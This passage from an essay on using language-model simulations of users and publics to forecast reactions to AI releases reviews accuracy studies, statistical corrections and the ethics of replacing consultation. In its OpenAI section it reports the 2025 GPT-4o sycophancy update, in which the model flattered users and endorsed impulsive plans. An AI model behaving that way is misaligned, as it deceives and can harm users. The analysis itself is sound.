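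In the four main comparisons, researchers recruited people to complete a task, so few of them had a reason to leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most of the customers were parents seeking a partner for an adult child, and 793 of the customers paid.

Chen took 374 of the conversations, stopped each at up to three points and had Claude write the parent's next message. A model with a different prompt then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 points too high for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 points too high for those who didn't. Non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one conversation, the simulated parent asked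 about the price where the real parent had said they were busy.

The error was especially large after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. A company that trained its agent on simulated customers would therefore teach it to sell too aggressively.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This cut the average error from +0.24 to −0.04, but the simulated messages were now 0.19 points too reluctant for buyers and still 0.10 points too keen for non-buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

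That seems too harsh. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations, but one will pay and the other will leave. A simulator that sees only the conversation must make the same prediction for both. Even a perfect simulator would seem to overstate the interest of people who later leave and understate that of people who later pay. For a company forecasting how customers will respond overall, the average error matters more, and a simple instruction greatly reduced it. Chen simulated only one message at a time, so whether the instruction would also produce an accurate sales forecast is unknown.

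### Attitude, intention and behaviour

An attitude is how someone feels about a product, an intention is what they plan to do, and behaviour is what they do. Kirk and colleagues measured all three in the same people. Participants rated each of the four chat models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The researchers also recorded which model each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each.

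People's ratings and hypothetical payments gave the same favourite model 72.3% of the time. But their stated favourite matched the model they used most only about 30% to 39% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Part of this gap comes from crude measures of behaviour. The instructions required people to talk to all four models, and someone may write more to a chatbot because it keeps misunderstanding them. Companies have the same problem when they treat heavy use as a sign of satisfaction.

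Between November 2023 and September 2025, the share of the same participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet 92.0% of participants agreed that their 2023 description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Knowing what they wanted from AI in 2023 would have given little basis for predicting the rise in daily use.

### The update that users liked at first

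Two episodes at OpenAI show what a forecast of public reaction would have to get right. Nobody appears to have published a simulation that was run before either episode, so they do not test whether simulations can make such a forecast.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version. The post's list of pre-release checks doesn't include simulated users.

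The A/B test used real people and the actual product, so it avoided every problem of simulation described above. It probably also measured people's first reactions correctly. But people may enjoy agreement in one conversation and object once they notice that the chatbot agrees with everything. In its first statement, which a user quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use changes over time.

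Ordinary simulated users would probably have approved of the update too. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, flattery improved a model's ranking about as much with simulated users as with real ones. Longer simulated conversations might have hidden the problem. The models tended to flatter real users more as those users became more flattering, but became slightly less flattering when simulated users did the same.

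A developer could still have used simulated users to look for the fault, for example by having thousands of personas describe reckless plans to ChatGPT while another model counted how often ChatGPT endorsed them. That would have revealed the behaviour without predicting how the public would react. Later effects are even harder to simulate. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that flattery from AI can make people less considerate towards others, an effect that a user's rating at the end of a chat would not reveal.

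### The removal that a minority could not accept

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. In a Reddit post protesting the change, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The post received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within days, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would return. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath (2025) that the strength of people's attachment had surprised him (*ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). OpenAI did not foresee this reaction, even though it had far more information about its users than any persona prompt contains.

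The average user's reaction would have been a poor guide. When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain one such person on average, and more than a third of samples would contain none. The 0.1% probably understates how many people cared in August, because by 2026 many had moved on and OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. But even if 1% of users lowered their rating from 5 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.04 points, and flattening makes such a minority even easier to miss.

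The protesters also had different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found emotional attachment in about 27% and reliance on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks in about 13%. Some paying customers mainly objected to losing the choice of model. These percentages are shares of protest posts, so they don't show how common each reason was among all users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found large differences between Japanese- and English-language users, so a forecast based on one group might not have worked for the other.

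OpenAI says that complaints about GPT-5 led it to change the personality of later models, and most users switched to them. But people protested again when it prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that during a live podcast interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the host said thousands of messages about the model were arriving. A forecast that most people would accept the newer models would have been right about usage but would have missed both protests.

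To predict the protests, a forecaster would have had to include attached users deliberately, since a random sample would contain few of them. *The GPT-4o Shock* suggests looking for signs such as sustained daily use and repeated returns to a model after the company announces that it will retire it. OpenAI could already see which users had sustained daily use before August 2025, and it could have interviewed some of them before removing the model.

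## Correcting simulated answers with human data

Interviewing some users before a release can show how far off a simulation is, and in which direction. Methods for making simulated answers more accurate differ mainly in how much human data they use. Rewording the prompt uses none. Researchers can also give the personas more detail, train the model on old surveys, or ask real people the same question and measure the error. Hullman and colleagues argue that better prompts and extra training can reduce the error but cannot guarantee its absence on the next question. They consider these methods useful for exploration, but think that confirming a result requires a statistical correction based on human answers.

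### Rewording the question

People tend to give pollsters the answer that sounds respectable, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Language models do this too. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) had three models play 5,441 respondents to the 2020 ANES on ten questions, such as whether to admit refugees or spend more on health insurance. On average, all three models leaned further towards the respectable answer than real people did.

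The researchers then tried several changes to the prompt. In one version, they asked how "this respondent" would answer instead of asking the persona directly, and worded four questions more neutrally. In another, they promised, as human interviewers often do, that nobody would judge the answers. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers fell from 0.078 to 0.059 with the third-person wording but rose to 0.121 with the promise. The third-person wording also helped the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, but not the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

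These gains may not carry over to other questions. The improvement for GPT-4.1 mini varied so much between questions that it could be due to the choice of questions. On the 2024 ANES, the new wording helped with four of eight repeated questions, the same four as in 2020. It clearly reduced the bias in all three of the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain on only two of ten questions. A developer with a new question would not know in advance whether the rewording would help, and for an AI product it may not be obvious which answer is respectable.

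### Giving personas stable differences

Simulated people also follow their party too closely, a problem that more detailed personas are meant to fix. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones. Researchers often try to weaken these correlations by making the model's word choice more random or adding a life story, but these remedies can work merely by making the personas answer less consistently. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8.1% of the time, while personas played by Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, switched 14.9% to 18.1% of the time with the usual remedies.

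Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting traits, stated in the prompt: how closely the person follows politics, which values matter to them, and on which issues they are more liberal or conservative than people with similar politics. Personas who follow politics closely have no such deviations, while those who rarely follow it have many. They then adjusted the model's probabilities so that each persona would answer more consistently, and shifted the answers to match the human totals for each party. After these changes, Qwen's personas switched sides 7.4% of the time.

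The researchers chose these settings using one survey and one model, then applied them almost unchanged to two more surveys and a second model. In all six combinations of survey and model, the new personas reproduced the correlations between opinions better than any alternative that answered equally consistently. Judging by the published scores, they closed about a fifth to two thirds of the gap between the best alternative's error and the error a second human sample would have. On the more advanced GPT-6.1 Sol, the personas beat the alternatives when the researchers matched only the overall totals, but not when they matched each party's totals. All three surveys were about American politics, so the method may not work in other countries or for questions about products.

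The last step is the main limitation for forecasting, because the method takes the human totals as an input and so cannot predict them. A developer that had already polled its customers could use such personas to explore which opinions go together, but not to find out how many customers like the product. The personas also overreacted to messages. News-style arguments moved real people by 0.10 standard deviations on average, Qwen's new personas by 0.39 to 0.48, and ordinary personas by 0.64.

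### Training on survey results

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Here, each example is a survey question, a group of people and the percentage of that group who chose each answer. The training adjusts the model until the probabilities it gives to the answers are close to those percentages.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models on the World Values Survey and held back some countries and topics for testing (*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*). These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which improved the most. The errors are Jensen–Shannon divergences.

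| New to the model | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Countries (eight in Africa) | 0.350 | 0.119 |
| Questions | 0.415 | 0.223 |
| Both countries and questions | 0.411 | 0.217 |
| A different survey, in familiar countries | 0.383 | 0.233 |

Training reduced the error in every test, but the error on new questions remained about twice as large as the error on familiar questions in new countries. A company launching a product needs answers to new questions. The table also overstates how much the method helps, because this model was unusually inaccurate before training. For a version of the same model without chat training, the average error fell only from 0.235 to 0.188.

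Cao and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned models the wrong country's name. Fine-tuning had cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's average error from 0.387 to 0.177, and the wrong name raised it only to 0.214. So about four fifths of the improvement came from learning how people generally answer surveys, not how people in particular countries do. All the models still made countries look too similar, and Cao and colleagues advise against using even the fine-tuned ones to simulate surveys today.

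In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 3,229 questions from Pew's panel, with answers from 22 groups of Americans. They measured error by Wasserstein distance. If the correct answer is "very likely", this measure counts "very unlikely" as a larger error than "somewhat likely". The error of the largest model, Llama 3 70B, fell from 0.138 to 0.094 on Pew surveys about other topics, and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Sampling noise alone would produce an error of about 0.03.

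The improvement also extended to groups missing from the training data. For the smallest model, training closed about 47% of the gap to the noise level for groups in the training data and 43% for the missing groups. This is probably the best evidence that a general correction can carry over to new material. More data would reduce error only slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data, equivalent to about 80,000 questions, would bring one model's error down to 0.07. They also leave open whether such models can track changing opinions, such as those about AI.

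### Measuring the error on the question itself

Prediction-powered inference uses a human sample to measure the model's error, so it doesn't require the model to be accurate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for machine-learning predictions in general, building on the difference estimator from survey statistics.

Suppose a developer plans to make its assistant remember every conversation unless the user turns this off, and wants to know what share of users approve. A model plays 100,000 users from the developer's records, and 62% of these simulated users approve. The developer also asks 1,000 randomly chosen users, and 48% approve. When the model plays those same 1,000 people, 61% approve, which is 13 points higher than their real answers. Subtracting 13 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 49%.

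In symbols, let Y be a person's real answer and f the simulated answer for that person, with 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. With N simulated users and n real ones,

estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f).

The first sum runs over the large simulated sample and the second over the people who answered. On average, the estimate equals

E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y].

The model's average is added once and subtracted once, so any bias cancels out, even if the model answers at random. This requires that both samples represent the same population and that nobody tuned the model on the answers used for the correction.

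A bad model still makes the estimate less precise. If the two samples are independent, the variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

The first term is close to zero when N is large. The second depends on how much the model's error varies from person to person. An error of 13 points for everyone would add nothing to it, but errors that are large for some people and small for others can make the corrected estimate noisier than the human survey alone.

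Researchers can prevent this by multiplying every simulated answer by a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the model. The second term then becomes

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n,

which is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). With unlimited simulated answers, the variance is then Var(Y)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. A human survey without any simulation would need n/(1 − r²) people to be equally precise.

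These are the results for the invented example:

| Method | Estimated approval | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated users, no correction | 62.0% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 real users only | 48.0% | 3.1 |
| Corrected, no weighting, r = 0.2 | 49.0% | 3.9 |
| Corrected, best weighting, r = 0.2 | 48.2% | 3.0 |
| Corrected, best weighting, r = 0.7 | 48.7% | 2.2 |

Without weighting, the correction removes the bias but gives the developer a less precise estimate than its 1,000 users alone would. If the correlation is 0.2, even the best weighting adds almost no precision.

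### How many interviews a simulation saves

The benefit of adding simulated answers to a survey depends on the square of r, the correlation between individuals' simulated and real answers to a single question, so a moderately good model saves few interviews. At r = 0.2, roughly the correlation that digital twins achieved in the 19 new studies, 1,000 interviews combined with simulated answers give an estimate as precise as about 1,042 interviews alone. At r = 0.7, they match about 1,961. Many of the high correlations that researchers report for simulations, such as 0.98 for the popularity of chat models, compare products, groups or messages rather than individuals, so they are weak evidence about r.

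In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) measured the benefit of adding AI predictions to survey data on 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 questions from a national health survey. They used more than three million census records for each survey as the large sample. Adding predictions from the best language models helped as much as surveying 2.8% more people on average for the opinion questions and 2.6% more for the health questions. Predictions from statistical models trained on other people's real answers helped more, equivalent to surveying about 7% to 12% more people. The gains were usually smaller for estimates of differences between groups than for estimates of averages.

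A language model may be more useful for a question that nobody has asked before. GPT-5 mini's predictions of how people rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about as good as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 people. With predictions that accurate, 1,000 interviews would give about as precise an estimate as 1,240 interviews without them. But age and income probably predict people's health ratings better than their opinions about a new AI product.

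*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* compares correction with prompting and fine-tuning. The four prompting and fine-tuning methods it tested missed the true averages by 35% to 86%. Correcting their estimates with answers from 100 people reduced the error to between 3% and 5%, much of which was probably the ordinary sampling error of a survey that small. Without weighting, the corrected estimates were on average only as precise as a human survey with 32% to 43% fewer people. With weighting, they were on average as precise as a human survey with 1% to 7% more people, and the best single result was equivalent to 14% more.

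A researcher with 1,000 human answers can use some to train the model and the rest to correct its simulated answers, but cannot use the same answers for both. In this study, the error was lowest when 200 went to training and 800 to correction.

Even a small gain can be worth paying for. If an interview costs $20, the 42 extra people at r = 0.2 are worth $840, while simulating 10,000 users at the price paid in the Singapore study would cost about $50. But if n is 0, there is no second sum with which to correct the simulated answers. The developer could use the error from an older question, but errors on questions about AI can change direction between questions. Correction can therefore make consulting people cheaper, but it still requires some people to answer the same question.

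Huang and colleagues suggest a more modest repair, limiting the number of simulated answers so that the margin of error stays wide enough to include the human figure. This rightly makes the result look less certain, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

### What to check before relying on a simulation

A developer should first decide which figure matters and how large an error it can accept. If it will turn memory on by default only when at least 60% of users approve, a simulated approval rate of 62% is useful only if the typical error is below about two points. A developer that only wants to choose three of ten descriptions of the feature to test on users can accept much larger errors.

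Some checks need no new human data. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked models how harmful men, women and the average person would consider various claims. The overall average must fall between the averages for men and women, but only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met this condition on at least 80% of claims. On claims where men and women should agree, such as that a circle is round, seven of nine models produced a significant difference between the sexes.

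A developer could run similar checks in an afternoon, for example by asking simulated people whether the assistant should crash less often. If young and old simulated people disagree, something is wrong with the set-up. But passing these checks is weak evidence of accuracy, and a fix can improve one property while making another worse. When Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on human ratings, the model matched the real differences between men and women on every topic, but its averages became less consistent.

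The next step is a small prospective test on the release itself, with a random sample of the users it will affect. They should see the same description as the model and be able to say they have no opinion. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum sample size, because the number depends on factors such as the response rate, how much answers vary and which subgroup matters. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is too small to confirm a vendor's claim of a 3-point error on one question.

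Comparing the simulation with a simpler forecast, such as the result for the last similar feature or the product team's guess, also shows whether the simulation is more accurate. If its average error is 6 points and the team's is 5, the team's guesses are the better forecast, even though an error of 6 points may sound decent on its own.

The estimate for each important group needs its own check. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, correcting the overall average for daily calorie intake reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. If older people make up a tenth of users, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 100 of them, giving a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the developer may have to invite more of them. Wei and Zhu note that the correction can't remove bias in the human survey. If annoyed users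 ignore the invitation, both the survey and the corrected estimate will be too favourable.

To check a forecast of how many people will turn memory off, the developer would need an A/B test instead of a survey.

Validating every question with real people would make the simulation unnecessary. A developer with 50 questions about the release could instead draw ten at random, put them to real users, and use the simulation's average error on those ten to estimate its error on the other 40. That estimate would be rough, and a few of the other answers may still be badly wrong, so the developer should ask real users any question that could stop the launch. The estimate also applies only to that release and that version of the model, so a developer that switches to a newer model for its next release would have to test again. Neumann and colleagues conclude from the mixed evidence that each new use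 needs its own validation.

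## Simulated publics in place of consultation

A developer that trusts its simulation may see little reason to keep consulting people. If the developer only wants a forecast, any accurate method will do. But people who have to live with a product may also want some influence over it, which they could lose if consultation ended.

### Who uses simulated publics

Market researchers seem to be the main users of simulated publics. *Synthetic data vs. human insights* (Hundrev, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Qualtrics in which 69% of researchers worldwide had used synthetic responses in the past year, and a study in which 60% of researchers opposed synthetic samples. Both figures could be right if many researchers try out questions on a language model but would not report its answers as findings. The 69% is therefore weak evidence about how often simulations replace people.

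Investors expect the market to grow. Simile, a company founded by several of the Stanford researchers behind the interview-based twins, raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation, five months after raising $100 million (TechCrunch, 2026, cited in Wang, Shan and Ku).

The polling organisation Gallup and its partner Simile have built simulated respondents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel, one for each member. Marlar and Ritter describe the project, whose interviews began in autumn 2025, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*. Gallup is now testing how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics and as the interviews age. Marlar and Ritter describe the first results as close enough to justify more research, especially on questions near the interview topics, but they give no error figures.

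In *Marginal Moments*, the research company Ipsos used AI personas to simulate voters in a British general election campaign. After reading statements by local candidates, four out of five personas switched to a candidate from a party they had not previously preferred. Real voters are harder to persuade than that. Ipsos concluded that personas cannot fully replicate people and are most useful for early creative work.

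Some companies offer simulation as a replacement for consultation. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) describes Pollitics, a French "virtual polling platform" that uses simulated people instead of a human panel. It also presents a tool for monitoring the economy around Lyon and Saint-Étienne, with about 100,000 simulated residents in 570 communes. The developers report results close to human polls, but only for broad questions that don't depend on recent events, and public reaction to an AI release usually depends on recent events.

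There is less evidence about governments. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes public institutions as increasingly using AI to anticipate reactions to climate laws or zoning reforms, but names no agency that has done so. Political campaigns have a more obvious reason to use simulated respondents, because they already pay for focus groups and have little time. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an article in a campaign trade magazine, Greenwood (2026) accepts that synthetic respondents may make some useful predictions but insists that they differ fundamentally from people.

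### What AI developers do

AI developers have consulted real people about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then used the resulting constitution, a written list of principles, to train an experimental model. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

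OpenAI also began in 2023, by paying ten outside teams to test ways of gathering public input. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in different countries to judge chatbot answers. It compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and changed some passages of the Spec.

The largest exercise, Global Dialogues, held six rounds in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*. Participants discussed trade-offs and disagreements before giving their views, unlike respondents to an ordinary poll. Some results would have been hard to guess. For instance, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities when it calculates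 a better outcome.

Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. The Collective Intelligence Project also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. It says its evaluations of AI models influenced release planning in 2025, but it doesn't name a release that changed.

None of these exercises gave the public a binding vote. The companies decided which results to adopt, so the consultation that simulations might replace is already fairly weak. Still, the disability principle shows that participants can get a company to consider an issue.

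Companies also support research on simulated populations. *MatrAIx* (2026), a project with 8.3 billion persona agents, thanks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others for funding, computing power, access to models or other help. This support is not evidence that any of them used the project's personas to decide on a release.

Model training offers a closer precedent. In 2022 Anthropic published a method in which a model, instead of people, uses written principles to judge which of two chatbot answers is less harmful. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the proposals to substitute AI for human participants. But the model applies the principles without simulating members of the public.

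Agnew and colleagues and eWEEK both warn against substituting simulated publics for real ones, but neither names an AI developer that has settled a release or a policy this way. For AI developers, then, this is a risk rather than a documented practice. The lack of a named case is only mildly reassuring, because a company could do it without telling anybody.

### The case for simulating

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals for replacing participants with AI, comprising 13 papers and three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned cost, eight aimed to make data more diverse and six aimed to protect people from harm. One of the papers put the cost at about a thirtieth of what online workers charge. Prices have since fallen much further. *MetaPersona* (2026) can construct a persona set of any size for under 50 cents.

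Because simulations cost little, a company can run them early in a product's development. It might survey customers only once, shortly before launch, when engineers have already spent months on the product and managers are reluctant to drop it. It could run a simulation as soon as it has a one-page description. If most of the simulated customers object that the product reads their private messages, even that rough result is enough reason to investigate while the design is still easy to change.

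Simulations also appeal to developers because they help keep plans secret. A developer cannot easily show an unannounced model to 1,000 strangers without a leak, but it can run a simulation on its own computers. However, companies can also ask a few people to sign confidentiality agreements, or describe a feature without saying who plans to build it. Many of the most important questions are not secret. For example, OpenAI could have asked users how they would feel about losing an older model without revealing anything about GPT-5.

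Protecting people from harm is a better argument for using simulations, where it applies. One of the reviewed papers proposes using them to study what to say to a suicidal person. Researchers could hardly expose people in crisis to an untested chatbot, so simulated users may be the only acceptable way to look for dangerous replies. Such a test shows how the chatbot behaves, but not how a person in crisis would react to it.

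Sellers of simulations also argue that critics are testing the wrong thing. In *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*, the research consultancy Naxion points out that most independent evaluations use respondents that researchers built themselves with a general-purpose model, because vendors seldom offer their products for testing. It argues that such tests are almost bound to find poor results. The complaint is fair for the simplest demographic personas, but it applies less to the interview-based twins, because Simile's founders helped to design them. Naxion also concedes that the best commercial products may not perform much better than published research suggests. Vendors could settle the question by letting outsiders test their products.

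### Groups that surveys seldom reach

Marlar and Ritter list hard-to-reach populations among the possible uses of simulated responses. This use is appealing because surveys often miss people who work nights, speak a minority language or distrust pollsters, and a model can simulate answers from any of them on request.

Most of the evidence suggests that simulations represent some demographic groups poorly. In Smith and colleagues' tests, digital twins were especially inaccurate for Black adults and Republicans, neither of which is a small group. Simulated people with impaired vision sounded more like sighted people imitating them than like people with impaired vision. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) expect synthetic responses to be generally less accurate for populations that cost more to reach.

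Mistakes about such groups are also hard to detect. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a survey of 1,000 people, such as Gallup's, will include about 20 of its members unless it deliberately recruits more. The margin of error for 20 people is about 22 percentage points, so a simulation could be wrong about the group by 15 points without anyone noticing.

Rothschild and colleagues suggest a more defensible use. Researchers would first run a simulation to find groups that may deserve more attention, then recruit extra people from those groups for the human survey. For example, if the simulation predicts that deaf users will struggle with a voice assistant, the developer can invite 100 deaf people to try it. If the prediction is wrong, the test would still cost some money, but the developer would learn the truth from deaf users themselves. The simulation could still miss a group that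 nobody thought to include.

### Why an accurate forecast would not be enough

These objections all concern accuracy, so better models might remove them. Agnew and colleagues argue that some problems would remain however good the models became. They start from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 argument that participation in public planning has to redistribute power to people who lack it, and that inviting them to take part is not enough.

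Agnew and colleagues draw two requirements from this. The first is representation, which means finding out what people need and responding as their views change. The second is inclusion, which means giving them some power over the process. Human participants can refuse to answer, withdraw, demand changes or tell a journalist that the project is unethical, but simulated participants won't do any of this on anyone's behalf. Replacing people with simulations therefore shifts power to the developer, even if every simulated answer is correct.

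Even a perfect forecast of the public's reaction would not amount to consulting the public, just as a perfect forecast of an election does not put anyone in office. Suppose a simulation correctly predicted that 70% of users would object to a chatbot that remembers every conversation. No user would have objected yet, and the developer could drop the feature, launch it anyway or wait until users had nowhere else to go.

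A third requirement, understanding, concerns what a researcher can learn. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that wanders into a lab where people are comparing two website designs, nudges the mouse, and accidentally records a 2 on the seven-point preference scale. The researcher can't count this as a vote for the first design, because nothing suggests that the alien prefers anything. A human participant's rating has meaning because the researcher can imagine being in that person's place. Language models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues think the possibility of "trading places" with them is still very limited.

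This third argument seems weaker than the others when the goal is a forecast. If simulated ratings reliably predicted human ones, a company could use them without knowing whether the model has preferences. The argument is stronger when a researcher wants to know why people object, because a model's explanation might be plausible but unrelated to anyone's actual reasons.

Defenders of simulation can fairly reply to the argument from power that ordinary polls and market research don't give people much power either. The company writes the questions, keeps the results private and may ignore them, so the public loses little influence if a simulation replaces that kind of poll. Agnew and colleagues would partly agree, since they also criticise shallow forms of participation. Their objection is much stronger when a simulation replaces something like Global Dialogues, where people can change one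 another's minds and raise problems the organisers had not considered.

Another reply is that simulation can come before consultation without replacing it. eWEEK warns that it could still end up replacing it, because tight budgets and political pressure favour whichever method is quicker. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo et al., 2026) describes how this could happen inside a political party. Simulated focus groups take hours rather than weeks, so strategists under pressure choose them over human ones. After several campaigns, the staff have had less practice at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm, or at noticing when a silence matters. They cannot recover those skills quickly when an important decision comes up.

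Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that people have made similar complaints about calculators and satellite navigation, but they argue that interpreting a conversation takes judgement that only regular practice can maintain. They also admit that a party with no tradition of talking to voters might gain from cheap simulations. The same is probably true of AI companies, since a start-up that has never interviewed a customer has fewer skills to lose than a large developer with a good user-research team. Novelli and colleagues present no data on how quickly these skills fade, so their warning is plausible but unproven.

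Agnew and colleagues allow for a compromise in which people help to decide what a simulation is for, check whether it represents them and object when it doesn't. Some people might be glad to let a simulation answer surveys for them, but the organisation should ask them first. A standing panel of digital twins could work this way if each person could see and correct their twin's answers. This would still take people's time, which would reduce the saving from using a simulation.

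### When a developer simulates its own critics

Simulating the public poses a particular problem for an AI developer that uses its own model, because the product being judged also simulates the people judging it. If the model tends to flatter, its simulated users may also tend to like flattery. If it has learned to describe its maker's safety measures favourably, its simulated sceptics may be persuaded too easily. No study has isolated this effect, but *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* advises researchers not to rely solely on language models to evaluate work done by language models.

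The developer also controls the set-up, so it can change the personas or the wording and rerun the simulation until the answer suits it. Novelli and colleagues call this "results shopping". Companies can do the same with human surveys, but each attempt costs thousands of dollars and leaves a billing record. A team might also rerun a simulation this way without intending to deceive.

Developers do have a strong reason to want accurate forecasts, because a company that misjudges its customers loses money. This incentive works fairly well for customers who can leave, but less well for people whom a product affects without their choosing it, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with AI, because their anger may never affect the developer's revenue.

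Using a competitor's model would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but it might not remove shared errors, since models from different companies tend to give similar answers. It would be safer to give the work to an outside team that commits to a method in advance and compares some of the results with real people's answers.

### Testing messages on simulated people

A simulated public can also help an organisation change people's minds without listening to them. The *MetaPersona* paper suggests screening marketing messages as one application, but warns that realistic simulated audiences could help someone make messages more persuasive. An AI company that opposed a safety law could write hundreds of arguments against it, try them on simulated voters overnight and publish only the most effective one for each group.

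Inaccurate toplines offer little protection against this, because a persuader only needs to know which message works best, and models rank messages better than they measure opinion. Suppose the real effects of the possible messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the simulated effects correlate with the real ones at 0.6. The expected advantage of the winning message over an average one is

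correlation × standard deviation × expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

This gives about 0.9 points for 10 messages (0.6 × 1 × 1.54) and about 1.5 points for 100 messages (0.6 × 1 × 2.51).

Campaigns and advertisers have tested messages on real people for decades, and an extra 0.6 points from ten times as many messages is a small gain. It could still decide a close vote, and the simulation costs almost nothing. Human testers also provide a safeguard, because someone whom a campaign pays to react to messages designed to keep Black voters at home can refuse or call a newspaper.

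Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries about leaders who learn what the public thinks from AI and then reflect it back to the public (interview in Karpas 2026, *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*). If a minister announces that voters want lighter rules for AI, based only on a simulation, some voters may adopt the view because it seems popular. A later poll of real people could then appear to confirm the simulation. Stromer-Galley also notes that human focus groups never captured public opinion perfectly, so leaders could always misreport it. A simulation makes this easier because it has no real participants who can object that they were misreported.

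### What the proposed rules permit

Professional bodies and researchers agree more than their headlines suggest. Most would allow simulations for trying out ideas and questions, and most reject using them to replace people. They disagree mainly about uses that fall between these two.

Pew Research Center has the strictest rule. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) rules out using AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. Pew's staff may use AI, with human review, to write code, sort open-ended answers into categories or help with copy-editing. They may also study simulations, and Pew published its own test of digital twins two days after Deane's post.

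NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, takes a more mixed position. Its *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* discusses the promise and pitfalls of synthetic respondents, and treats good human data as essential to trustworthy research. But NORC has also told an industry conference that it is developing a way to improve synthetic data with ten years of its own survey results. On this view, human data are essential partly because simulations need them. Verian, a research agency that works for governments, is firmer, holding that a synthetic sample cannot replace real responses in policy research.

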